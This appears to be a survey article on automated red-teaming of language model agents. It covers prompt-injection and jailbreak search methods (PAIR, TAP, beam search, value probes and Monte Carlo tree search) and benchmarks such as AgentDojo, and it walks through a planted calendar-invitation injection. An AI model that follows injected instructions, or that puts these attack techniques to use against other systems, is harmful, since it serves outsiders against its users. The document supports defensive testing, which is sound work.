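# Planning and tree search algorithms as automated adversaries against language model agents

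## Attacking a language model agent as a search problem

Developers test language model agents with automated adversaries, which are programs that search for inputs that make an agent do something harmful or unauthorised. An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps by calling tools such as email, a browser or a terminal. The adversary drafts an attack, runs the agent on it, scores the outcome and tries again, sometimes hundreds of times. Developers use the results to measure how easily an outsider could misdirect the agent, and to train it to resist. The search methods come from planning and optimisation. Beam search keeps only a fixed number of the most promising partial attacks at each step. Monte Carlo tree search runs most of its trials on branches that have done well so far. Evolutionary search alters and recombines successful attacks, and reinforcement learning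 changes the weights of the model that writes the attacks.

The practice of using one language model to attack another goes back to Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They had one model write test questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot and used a classifier to flag offensive replies, collecting tens of thousands of them. Unlike that chatbot, which could only produce text, an agent can also send messages, delete files and make payments, and it reads text that neither its user nor its developer wrote.

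### Agents, jailbreaks and prompt injections

The word "agent" has no settled definition, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, offers a working definition of an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks on a user's behalf. In most agents, the model receives a system prompt from the developer and a request from the user. It then writes some reasoning, calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats these steps until the task is done. The full record of reasoning, tool calls and results is called the agent's trajectory.

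The weakness lies in how the model receives its input. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) explain in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that the software flattens the system prompt, the user's request and every tool result into one sequence of tokens. Special markers show where each part begins, but nothing in the model's architecture keeps the parts separate, so the model processes a sentence in a stranger's email through the same mechanism as the user's instructions. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, compares the flaw with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

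Attacks differ mainly in who supplies the text. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants help that the model is trained to refuse. In a direct prompt injection, the user instead tries to override the developer's instructions, for instance to extract the system prompt. The two overlap, since overriding the system prompt is one way to get forbidden output. In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent will read while working for somebody else. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the agent to a customer service worker who acts for an employer while strangers try to mislead them. According to OpenAI, the most effective real attacks now look more like social engineering than blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions.

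An office assistant agent might have access to a user's calendar and email. The user asks it to count and summarize the appointments on 15 May. An outsider has sent an invitation for that day with text in its description field meant to make the assistant email a short greeting to an address the user never mentioned. The greeting is harmless, but an assistant that sends it has followed an outsider's instruction.

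*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies two yes-or-no checks to the finished trajectory, one for the attacker's task and one for the user's. Refusing is enough against a jailbreak, because the request itself is harmful. But an assistant that stops work when it sees a suspicious invitation has blocked the attacker and failed the user, who still does not know how many appointments there are. The assistant has to ignore the attacker's instructions in the invitation and still use the rest, including the time and place of the meeting.

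A tester who counts only blocked attacks will overrate some defences. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter that screens incoming data for injections cut a fixed attack's success against DeepSeek-v4-Pro to zero. But with the filter in place and no attack present, the agent completed only 54.4% of ordinary tasks, down from 89.5%.

### Attacker, target and scorer

An automated test has an attacker, a target and a scorer. In each round, the attacker writes candidate inputs, the target runs on them, the scorer rates the candidates, the procedure selects which to keep, and the attacker updates before the next round. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) finds this cycle in gradient methods, reinforcement learning, search and human red teaming.

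The scorer can be an automatic check, a program that inspects the environment afterwards. For the office assistant, the program would look for an email to the stranger's address. The scorer can also be a judge, a second language model that reads what the agent did and rates how far the attack got. Hofer and colleagues' judge gives 1 to 10 points for signs that the agent intends to follow the planted instruction. The attacker can use partial credit to tell which failed attacks came close, though a judge can be wrong.

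In He and colleagues' model of indirect injection, the attacker can insert text into the data that tools return but cannot change the system prompt, the user's request, the agent's earlier actions or the model's weights. NIST lists the ability to alter such data (resource control) separately from the ability to run the model and see its output (query access). Anyone who can send an invitation has resource control, but running the assistant repeatedly to see which invitation works also requires query access. A developer testing its own product has both.

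What the attacker may see matters just as much. Nasr and colleagues set out three levels:

- white-box access, which includes the model's weights and internal states and lets the attacker compute gradients
- black-box access with scores, in which the attacker also sees the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs
- generation-only access, in which the attacker sees the finished output and nothing else

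Developers can give their own attacker more information about an agent than outsiders can get. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that sends each draft attack to a simulator of the browser agent. The simulator returns the agent's full reasoning and actions, which OpenAI hides from outside users, and the attacker revises the draft before finalizing it.

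Attackers also differ in how much they know about the particular case. Hofer and colleagues distinguish an attacker who knows the exact user task and the contents of the environment from one who must write a single injection that works across many tasks. The outsider with the invitation is probably closer to the second, since they did not know that the user would ask about 15 May.

With white-box access, an attacker can use gradients instead of searching over wordings, because gradients show which token changes make a chosen output more likely. This helps less against agents, whose trajectories alternate between generated text and tool calls, because gradients do not flow through a tool call. Hofer and colleagues worked around this by optimising the injection to make the model likely to begin its response with a sentence agreeing to the attacker's request. On 80 pairs of user task and attacker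 task, this gradient attack succeeded 24.1% of the time against the small open model Qwen3-4B, while a tree search that saw only the agent's responses reached 45.2%. They attribute the gradient attack's lower success rate to its instability at practical amounts of compute.

### The attack as a decision process

In *Value Probes*, Jao and Lampinen (2026) treat automated auditing as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model for repeated decisions under uncertainty. It has states, actions, transitions between states, and rewards. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and the chosen action. Their attacker holds a conversation with the target. The attack on the office assistant can be modeled the same way, though the details differ.

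| Part | Attack by conversation | Attack by planted invitation |
|---|---|---|
| State | The conversation so far | The user's request, plus every draft tried, with its trajectory and score |
| Action | The attacker's next message | The next draft of the invitation's text |
| Transition | The target's reply, which varies by chance | A fresh run of the assistant on that draft, which also varies by chance |
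| Reward | A judge's score from 0 to 1 | 1 if the greeting goes out, otherwise 0 |

The two columns differ in whether the target can see the attacker's earlier attempts. In a conversation, the earlier messages stay in the target's context and shape its next reply. With the invitation, the tester restores the calendar and mailbox before every run, so the assistant starts afresh and only the attacker keeps a record of the earlier drafts.

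Suppose the first draft simply asks for the greeting. The assistant summarises the day's appointments and sends nothing, so the reward is 0. The attacker reads the trajectory and writes a second draft that presents the greeting as part of preparing for the meeting. The assistant mentions the greeting in its reasoning but still sends no email, so the reward is again 0. A third draft, built on the second, succeeds and earns a reward of 1.

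By reward alone the second draft was as worthless as any other failure, yet it led somewhere. A value function captures that difference. It gives each state the reward collected there plus the discounted reward still to come:

V(s) = r(s) + γ · E[V(s′)]

Here r(s) is the reward in state s, s′ is the state that follows, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E is an average over the actions the attacker tends to choose and over the target's chance variation. The value of a state under the best possible play replaces the attacker's habits with its best available action:

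V(s) = r(s) + γ · max E[V(s′)]

The maximum runs over actions, and the average now covers only the target's variation. Jao and Lampinen set γ to 0.9. If each draft always leads to the next and the search ends with the third, the states after the third, second and first drafts have values of 1, 0.9 and 0.81. If only half of the possible revisions of the second draft succeeded and the rest led nowhere, the state after that draft would have a value of 0.45 under the first equation.

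Nobody knows these values at the start, so a search has to estimate them. It also has to decide how many branches to keep. Jao and Lampinen treat the two as separate choices, so a tester can combine one way of exploring the tree with any way of ranking its branches.

Testers usually want to find the single worst thing a target can be made to do, so Jao and Lampinen report the highest judge score in an audit. The formalism's value function instead adds scores up. The two aims roughly agree when a reward comes once and ends the search, as with the greeting. They can conflict when a judge gives partial credit at every turn. For example, ten turns at 0.3 each have a discounted sum of about 1.95, which is more than the value of one outright success.

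### Conversation turns, tool calls and attempts

The literature on red teaming uses "multi-step" for three different things, and a reader who mixes them up will misread the results.

Sometimes a step in the search is a turn of conversation. Jao and Lampinen's audits run for up to 12 turns. NIST describes an attack named Crescendo that opens with harmless-looking messages and gradually works towards a jailbreak. An outsider who plants an invitation cannot do this, because they are not part of the conversation.

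A step can also be a tool call by the target. The attack on the office assistant takes only two calls, one to read the calendar and one to send the greeting, but OpenAI reports that its trained attacker found injections that steer the browser agent through tens or hundreds of steps. Long chains make success harder to define. *T-MAP* (2026), which attacks agents through the user's own prompt, sorts trajectories into four grades: the agent refuses, its tool calls end in errors, it completes part of the harmful task, or it completes all of it. An agent's agreement alone doesn't make an attack successful, because the agent may then call the wrong tool and do no damage.

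The remaining sense is an attempt by the attacker, which consists of writing a draft, running the target, and looking at the result. The three drafts of the invitation are three attempts, however many tool calls each run involved.

These quantities multiply. Fifty attempts on an agent that makes ten tool calls per run require 500 tool calls. In Jao and Lampinen's beam search, a single audit with four live conversations, two candidate messages for each, and 12 turns requires 96 replies from the target. The query budget, the number of times an attacker may run the target, is a fairer basis for comparison than any count of "steps", though longer runs still use more compute.

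### Independent attempts

The simplest attacker uses single-shot generation, writing one attack from a description of the task. Best-of-N sampling generates N attacks independently and keeps the best. It is the natural baseline for search because it shows how much repetition alone improves on a single attempt.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

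1 − (1 − p)^N

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 89.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If each attempt at an attack has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 69th attempt. A 1% success rate is therefore a significant risk for an agent that reads thousands of emails. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports on a contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model. Contestants learn as they go, so their attempts are not independent and the calculation applies to them only loosely.

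It can also mislead when p is an average. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, staff tried to make an agent carry out five malicious tasks. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If every task had had a 57% chance of success on each independent attempt, at least one of the 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded, but the tasks were not equally hard.

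*T-MAP* compares the two baselines. Single-shot generation produced one prompt for each of 64 combinations of risk and attack style, and on average 1.9% of these prompts led to a fully completed harmful task. Independent repetition, with 300 prompts spread over the same combinations, reached 10.0%. The formula gives about 9% for five attempts at a 1.9% success rate, though the close match is partly luck. In the Slack environment, the single-shot rate was zero, so the formula gives zero for any number of attempts, yet repetition reached 10.9%.

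Published success rates also need to be read carefully. Hofer and colleagues report that their tree search succeeds against GPT-5 roughly 5% of the time, and that at least one of four independent attempts succeeds 30% of the time. Four attempts at 5% each cannot yield more than 20%, even if their successes never coincide, so the two figures must have been counted differently or come from different cases.

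"Attempt" also means different things in different studies. CAISI repeated the same attack 25 times, so outcomes could differ only because of randomness in the agent. *T-MAP*'s baseline used new prompts, so its outcomes could also vary with the attacker's writing. Running each of N new prompts once and picking the best also favours lucky ones. A prompt that worked once may fail on most later runs, so a tester has to rerun it to estimate its true success rate.

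Feedback helps an attacker only if it gives a higher chance of success than independent attempts with the same query budget. Suppose that drafts of the invitation succeed 1% of the time. One hundred independent drafts then give a 63% chance of at least one success. If the attacker learns enough from its first 20 drafts to raise the rate to 5% for the other 80, the chance rises to 98.6%. If the first 20 instead lead it to keep refining an idea that can never work, the chance stays at 18%, well below the 63% it would have without feedback.

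### AgentDojo

Many experiments on injection attacks use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test bed that simulates four settings: Workspace (email, calendar and cloud storage), Slack, Travel and Banking. Each has tools that read and change a stored state, such as an inbox or an account balance. A user task is an ordinary request, such as the question about a day's appointments. An injection task is an attacker's goal, from sending a generic email to leaking a security code. The attack's text is inserted at placeholders in the data, which mark where outsiders could plausibly write.

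The test cases pair every user task with every injection task in the same setting. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks, which made 629 cases. *SecOPD* (2026) lists 949 cases for version 1.2.1, with all of the increase in Workspace, which grew from 240 cases to 560. A user task can take up to 18 tool calls, and an injection task up to 20 steps.

Automatic checks decide the outcome by inspecting the agent's output and the state before and after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided a language model as judge because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge as well. They report three numbers:

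- benign utility, the share of user tasks solved with no attack present
- utility under attack, the share of test cases in which the agent solves the user task without side effects from the attack
- targeted attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal

The checks also have faults. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) found cases in which the injection overwrites information that the user task needs, such as the amount on a bill, so no agent could complete the task even if it resisted the attack. They also found a check that requires exactly one new message in an inbox, so it fails an agent that sends the right message and another one. After their fixes, the utility under attack of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rose from 60.9% to 72.2%.

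AgentDojo's ready-made attacks have become outdated faster than its tasks. The strongest of the original four is a fixed message telling the agent to do something important before the user's task. It is sensitive to small details, and addressing GPT-4o by another model's name cut its success rate from 45.8% to 23.7%. Debenedetti and colleagues gained about ten percentage points by keeping whichever of the four messages worked best on each case, which is a crude form of search. *AutoDojo* reports that its fixed attack succeeds less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no added defence.

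A low success rate for fixed attacks is weak evidence that an agent will resist an attacker that adapts. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute had red teamers write new injections for Claude 3.5 Sonnet using some of the Workspace tasks, then tested them on held-out tasks. The new injections succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing attack. Automated search can produce a similar gap. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, but Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search raised the rate to 96%.

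## Beam search and pruned trees

An attacker that learns from failed attempts can keep revising one draft, or it can revise several at once and drop the ones that look weakest. Beam search takes the second approach. At each step it turns every surviving candidate into several new ones, scores them, and keeps only the best, up to a fixed number called the beam width. Jao and Lampinen trace the method to HARPY, a speech recognition system from 1976. The computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the computation needed to explore every branch grows exponentially.

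### PAIR

Jailbreak researchers started with a simpler method that has no branches. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). In PAIR, an attacker language model writes a prompt, the target answers it, and a judge decides whether the answer counts as a jailbreak. If it doesn't, the attacker receives the prompt, answer and score, writes a short assessment of what to improve, and tries again. The attacker sees all its previous attempts, but the target sees only the newest prompt.

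A tester with a limited number of queries can run a few long chains of revisions or many short ones. Chao and colleagues found that most of PAIR's successes came on the first or second attempt in a chain. In chains of more than 50 attempts, performance dropped because the attacker got stuck in a loop. They settled on 30 parallel chains of three attempts each, for a maximum of 90 queries. With these settings, PAIR found jailbreaks for 88% of 100 harmful requests against Vicuna-13B, an open model, and for 48% against GPT-4. It found jailbreaks for 4% against Llama-2 and none against Claude 2.

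Running thirty chains of three attempts each is close to best-of-N sampling with a little feedback added. In *Tree of Attacks*, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) identified two weaknesses in this setup. Many of the opening prompts followed nearly identical strategies, probably because every chain began with the same empty history. Most prompts also drifted off topic. For example, an attacker meant to find out how to cut down a stop sign might instead ask how to repair a fallen one, which the target will answer.

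### Tree of Attacks with Pruning

Mehrotra and colleagues' own method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), adds branches to PAIR and removes the weak ones. It repeats four steps:

1. The attacker writes four revisions of every prompt still in play, using the history of that prompt's branch.
2. An evaluator model discards revisions that no longer ask for what the tester wants. This happens before the target sees them, so it costs no queries.
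3. The target answers the remaining prompts, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. A score of 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search.
4. If more than ten prompts are left, the ten with the highest scores survive. The program breaks ties arbitrarily.

The first round produces four prompts, the second 16, and each later round up to 40, so ten rounds need at most 340 queries. Mehrotra and colleagues give a simpler upper bound of 400 (ten prompts × four revisions × ten rounds). Most searches end much sooner. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes TAP as beam search over prompts, with the fourth step setting the beam width.

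The table compares TAP with PAIR on 50 harmful requests. Success is the share of requests for which GPT-4 judged that the method had found a jailbreak. All the target models are several generations old.

| Target | TAP success | TAP mean queries | PAIR success | PAIR mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
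| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |
| Llama-2 7B | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |

The judge had a false positive rate of 13%, which may have made TAP look better than it was. When the researchers assessed the answers themselves, TAP's lead on GPT-4 Turbo was 18 percentage points, compared with 40 in the table.

Mehrotra and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Without branching, the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%, even though they ran the single chain 40 times per request to make up for its smaller size. Without the off-topic filter, the success rate fell to 72% and the mean number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. On 50 requests, those drops amount to 18 and six fewer successes, and chance could partly explain the drop of six more easily than the drop of 18.

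Removing the off-topic filter lowers the success rate because the beam holds only ten prompts. If the attacker writes more than ten off-topic prompts in a round, they can displace all the on-topic ones. The attacker is also more likely to write an off-topic prompt if its previous one was off-topic.

These tests don't isolate the effect of the fourth step, which keeps only the highest-scoring prompts. A tree with one revision per prompt never holds more than one prompt at a time, so there is nothing to rank, and the version without the filter still kept the ten highest-scoring prompts. The 36-point loss could therefore come from having fewer branches or from being unable to choose among them. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) also found that branching helps, with an average gain of 9.8 percentage points from training an attacker on dialogue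 trees, but that comparison doesn't separate the two explanations either.

### Pruned trees against agents

TAP needs changes before it can attack an agent. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes tests in which an injection in an email or calendar event had to make the agent leak private information, such as a passport number, from a conversation the attacker could not see. One injection had to work across many conversations, so the testers ran each draft on a batch of 25 to 50 conversations. At 50 runs per draft, 2,000 queries are enough to test only 40 drafts.

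The testers found judge scores useless for ranking these drafts, because the agent either made the right tool call containing the private information or didn't. They used edit distance instead, which counts the changes needed to turn the agent's output into the intended call. An agent that called the right function but left out the passport number was closer to the goal than one that did something unrelated. Hofer and colleagues, however, got useful rankings from a judge in their version of TAP. Their judge rated signs that the agent intended to comply, while the original TAP judge rated how harmful an answer was, so the two findings needn't conflict.

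TAP's success rate against an undefended version of Gemini 2.0 was close to 100% in nearly all settings, usually with fewer than a few thousand queries. The rate is the share of 500 held-out conversations in which the injection worked. It is slightly optimistic because the testers used those same conversations to pick the best of fewer than 20 injections.

The same tests included a beam search over individual tokens. It starts with a plain request for the private information, appends random tokens, and keeps them if they raise the probability that the agent makes the harmful call. It tracks several candidates at once and drops those with low scores. Its success rates were similar to TAP's, but it usually needed more queries. It works only if the attacker can see or approximate the model's output probabilities.

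### Beam search over conversations

TAP's tree contains different versions of a single prompt. In Jao and Lampinen's study, the tree contains conversations, and each level adds one message from the attacker and one reply from the target.

The baseline is Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. A tester gives Petri a short description of a scenario. An auditor model then talks to the target as its user and invents tools and their results. It can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try a different approach. Afterwards, a judge scores the transcript for traits such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

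In Petri, the auditor decides when a line of conversation isn't working. Jao and Lampinen give that decision to a program, which maintains four conversations at once. For each one, the auditor proposes two possible next messages, and the target answers all eight. The program scores the eight extended conversations, keeps four, and repeats this for 12 turns. A conversation kept at one turn can be dropped at the next if others score higher.

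The 96 replies that each audit requires are the product of the beam width b, the k candidate messages per conversation and the T turns:

b · k · T = 4 · 2 · 12 = 96

Exploring every branch would require far more replies than a pruned search. With one opening and two messages tried at every point, a full tree of 12 turns requires 2 + 4 + … + 2^12 = 8,190 replies.

Ranking the candidates may take more compute than running the conversations. When a language model does the ranking, Jao and Lampinen call it three times per candidate and take the median score, because its scores vary. This adds 3 · 96 = 288 calls to a large model in every audit. Judging the final result takes additional compute with any ranking method.

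### A value estimate from the target's activations

Jao and Lampinen avoided those 288 calls by reading the ranking from the target's activations, the large set of internal numbers a model computes for each token as it processes text. Earlier research had found that simple linear formulas can extract properties such as truthfulness or deception from activations. Jao and Lampinen asked whether activations also indicate where a conversation is heading.

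They first needed examples of conversations with known values. They took trees of conversations from earlier audits, in which a judge had scored every reply from 0 to 1, and worked backwards from the end of each branch. The last reply's value is its own score. Every earlier point gets its own score plus 0.9 times the value of what followed, and where the audit had tried several continuations there are two ways to combine them:

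V_mean(s) = r(s) + 0.9 · (mean of V_mean over the continuations tried)

V_max(s) = r(s) + 0.9 · (highest V_max among the continuations tried)

This is the Bellman backup, which applies the two value equations given earlier to recorded data.

For example, suppose the auditor has tried two messages at the same point in a conversation. The reply to message A scores 0.2, and the reply after that scores 1. The reply to message B scores 0.4, and the reply after that scores 0. Then A leads to a state worth 0.2 + 0.9 · 1 = 1.1, and B to one worth 0.4. Ranking by current score would favour B even though A has the higher value. If the state before both messages scores 0.1, its value is 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.75 = 0.775 under the first formula and 0.1 + 0.9 · 1.1 = 1.09 under the second.

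Jao and Lampinen then predict these values from the target's activations. For each exchange, the program averages the activations at one layer over all the exchange's tokens to get a vector h. The predicted value is a weighted sum of h's entries, V̂ = wᵀh, with the weights w fitted by ordinary regression. They call this predictor a value probe, and train a separate one for each behaviour and model size while keeping the target's own weights fixed. The probe adds almost no computation during a search, since the target has to compute the activations anyway.

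### How much comes from the ranking

The experiment covered 18 behaviours, including sycophancy, blackmail and disregard for animal welfare. The targets were Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the auditor throughout. Jao and Lampinen compared five methods, running ten audits for each combination of method, behaviour and model size, or 2,700 in all. They stopped each Petri audit once it had used as many tokens as the matching beam search. When the auditor's and the target's token counts gave different cut-off points, they used the later one, which favoured Petri.

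The most informative of the five methods is a beam search that picks its four survivors at random. It has the same width, number of candidates and number of turns as the others, but does not rank candidates. Comparing it with Petri measures the effect of the search's structure, and comparing it with the ranked searches measures the effect of ranking. The table gives the highest judge score in an audit, averaged over the 18 behaviours.

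| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Beam search, random survivors | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Beam search, mean-value probe | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Beam search, max-value probe | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Beam search, Claude Opus 4.8 as judge | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Random selection alone beat Petri by 0.24 on the smallest model and by 0.15 on the other two, and scored higher on 14 or 15 of the 18 behaviours at each size. The probes added another 0.06 to 0.10. The 95% confidence interval for each of these differences excluded zero. So the structure of the search accounts for roughly two thirds of the total gain, and a tester who can't read a model's activations could still get most of that gain.

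A simple probe also ranked conversations about as well as a much larger judge model. The judge did slightly better than the mean-value probe on the smallest Gemma and slightly worse on the largest, where its advantage over random selection (0.04) was too small to distinguish from chance. On the larger models, the mean-value and maximum-value probes performed about equally well, perhaps because the mean and maximum of only two continuations are usually close.

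Probes are hard to train on a well-behaved model because it produces few examples of bad behaviour. Jao and Lampinen got around this by running conversations from audits of the 4-billion-parameter model through a larger model, collecting the larger model's activations, and keeping the original judge scores. The resulting probes scored within about 0.01 of those trained on the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models' own conversations. They also worked on Gemma 4 31B, a newer model, scoring 0.79 against 0.68 for random selection. A developer could therefore train a probe on an old model and use it on a new one from the first day.

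The random beam search is a good control, but it doesn't show how branching compares with plain repetition. Eight separate 12-turn conversations would also take 96 replies, and the experiment had no such group. Petri is a different comparison because it differs from the beam search in both how the auditor works and the number of branches. Some of the structural gain could come from having more attempts to choose from. The token matching covers the auditor and the target, but leaves out the 288 ranking calls and the audits needed to train a probe.

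The judge rates how strongly the target's replies exhibit a behaviour or move towards it, so an average score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of audits succeeded. The highest of many noisy scores also tends to be too high. And because judge scores supply both the probe's training data and the final result, a probe could learn to find conversations that score highly without eliciting the behaviour. Jao and Lampinen describe several checks for a related problem, in which the judge or the probe responds to the description of the experiment. One is to remove the behaviour's name from the transcript and see whether the judge's score changes.

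Their earlier work on a different kind of probe shows how easily such shortcuts arise. They trained probes to tell conversations that exhibited a behaviour from matched ones that didn't. When a separate model had written the matched replies, the probe scored 0.94 (0.5 is chance) on test data made the same way, but averaged only 0.51 on data made in other ways. It had probably learned to recognise the other model's style.

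The study's auditor talks to the target directly and tries to bring out the model's own bad tendencies, whereas the outsider who attacks the office assistant plants an invitation and has no conversation to steer. A developer could in principle rank drafts of the invitation using the assistant's activations as it processes them, but Jao and Lampinen didn't test this. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so anyone who can only reach the target through an API can't use it. All the targets were Gemma models.

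### When pruning discards a good branch

Beam search never goes back to a branch that it has dropped, so one bad ranking can lose a successful attack for good.

Sometimes the scores don't help the search choose which drafts to keep. The draft invitation that led the assistant to mention the greeting in its reasoning without sending it was a near miss, but an automatic check gives it a 0, the same as every other failure. If a TAP-style search has 16 drafts after its second round, all with a score of 0, it keeps ten of them arbitrarily. If it chooses at random, it has a 37.5% chance of discarding the near miss. In a later round with 40 drafts, the chance would be 75%.

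Partial credit breaks those ties, but it can mislead if it reflects only what has happened so far. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) tests an attack that explores several conversations in parallel and drops the low-scoring ones at each turn. That rule works poorly for attacks like Crescendo, which open with harmless-looking messages and so score low at first. A blunter conversation may score slightly higher, take the place of such an attack, and then stall, as message B did in the example above. Hofer and colleagues' judge could make a similar mistake because it scores only an agent's first response, and the agent might act on an injection several tool calls later.

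A value estimate is supposed to keep beam search from pruning conversations that score low now but would succeed later. How much it helps in red teaming is unclear, because Jao and Lampinen did not compare it with a method that ranks conversations by their current score. Even their judge forecast the next few turns. A probe also learns only from continuations that earlier audits tried, so if no auditor found the message that would have exploited a promising opening, the training data record that opening as worthless. The target also answers each candidate message only once, so a good message can be pruned because of an unlucky reply.

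The clearest measurements of pruning errors come from mathematics. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) had two 7-billion-parameter models solve problems by repeated sampling and by beam search, in which a trained verifier ranked the partial solutions. They counted a problem as solved if at least one finished solution was correct, just as a tester would count an attack as successful if at least one attempt worked.

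Beam search did better when each method could finish only one solution. On a set of school-level word problems, it led by more than 20 percentage points at one solution but had fallen behind at 16. On harder competition problems, with a different verifier, it fell behind at four solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32. This happened even though the second verifier was a value function, which estimated the chance of reaching the right answer from a partial solution. The comparison also favored beam search, which generated eight candidates at every step for each solution it finished.

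To find the cause, Yu and colleagues completed each partial solution several times to see whether it could still lead to the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the verifier discarded all the good partial solutions at some step. The losses were worse on harder problems and on problems unlike those in the verifier's training data. That should worry a red teamer, because a well-defended agent is a hard problem and a newly released one is unfamiliar. The percentages may not carry over to attacks, because an early mistake usually ruins a proof or a calculation, while an attacker can often recover from a weak message.

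Widening the beam helps up to a point. A search with a width of one fails as soon as a single worthless candidate outscores all the good ones, while a width of four means it takes four such candidates. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) derives this tolerance formally and concludes that a wider beam reduces the problem without removing it. The search keeps the highest-scoring candidates at every step, and these tend to be ones the scorer has overrated. A wider beam also costs more money, since going from four conversations to eight in Jao and Lampinen's set-up would double the target's replies to 192.

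A beam also holds less varied conversations than its width suggests, because survivors often descend from the same parent. If four parents each produce two candidates and four of the eight survive at random, any two survivors have a one in seven chance of sharing a parent. After 12 turns, the chance that two of the final conversations began with different exchanges is (6/7)^11, or about 18%. A ranking that consistently favours one line of conversation would reduce the variety faster. Monte Carlo tree search addresses this by keeping weak-looking branches in the tree and occasionally returning to them.

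## Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search became famous through programs that play Go, a game in which a move that looks weak can prove useful much later. In multi-turn attacks such as Crescendo, a message that seems to achieve little can likewise help the attack succeed later in the conversation.

### The four steps

Monte Carlo tree search builds its tree by repeating four steps. *LLaVAShield* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses it to attack vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Each node in its tree is one turn of a conversation: the attacker's message and the target's reply.

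1. **Selection.** Starting from the root, the program follows the branch with the highest selection score until it reaches a node that still has room for new branches.
2. **Expansion.** The attacker writes a new message at that point, the target replies, and a judge rates the replies so far from 1 to 5.
3. **Simulation.** The program continues the conversation for a few more turns to see where it leads. The last judge score s gives the reward, (s − 1)/4, which lies between 0 and 1.
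4. **Backpropagation.** The program adds this reward to the running averages of the new node and of every node above it.

If the simulated conversation ends with a score of 4, the reward is 0.75. A node higher up with nine visits and a mean reward of 0.30 then has ten visits and a mean of 0.345.

Monte Carlo tree search uses simulation to estimate how promising a branch is, whereas beam search uses learned value estimates. Simulation needs no training data, but the target has to reply to every simulated message.

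### The UCT rule

The usual selection score is called UCT, short for upper confidence bounds applied to trees:

score = mean reward + c · √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of visits to the branch, N is the number of visits to its parent, and c sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus for branches with few visits. The search tries unvisited branches first.

Suppose an attacker has tried two approaches in the invitation to the office assistant, and a judge has given them partial credit. The parent node has 20 visits, and c is 1.

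| Branch | Visits | Mean reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| B | 5 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 1.02 |

The next run goes to B, although A has the better record. If two more runs of B then yield no reward, B's score falls to 0.84 while A's stays at about 0.85, and the search goes back to A. With c below about 0.46, the search would have stayed with A from the start.

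When every run scores 0, all branches have the same mean score, so the selection rule picks whichever branch has the fewest visits and the search spreads its trials evenly. This can continue for a long time if an automatic check rewards only complete success.

Huang and colleagues use a variant called PUCT, which also takes account of a prior P, an advance guess at how promising each move is:

score = mean reward + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

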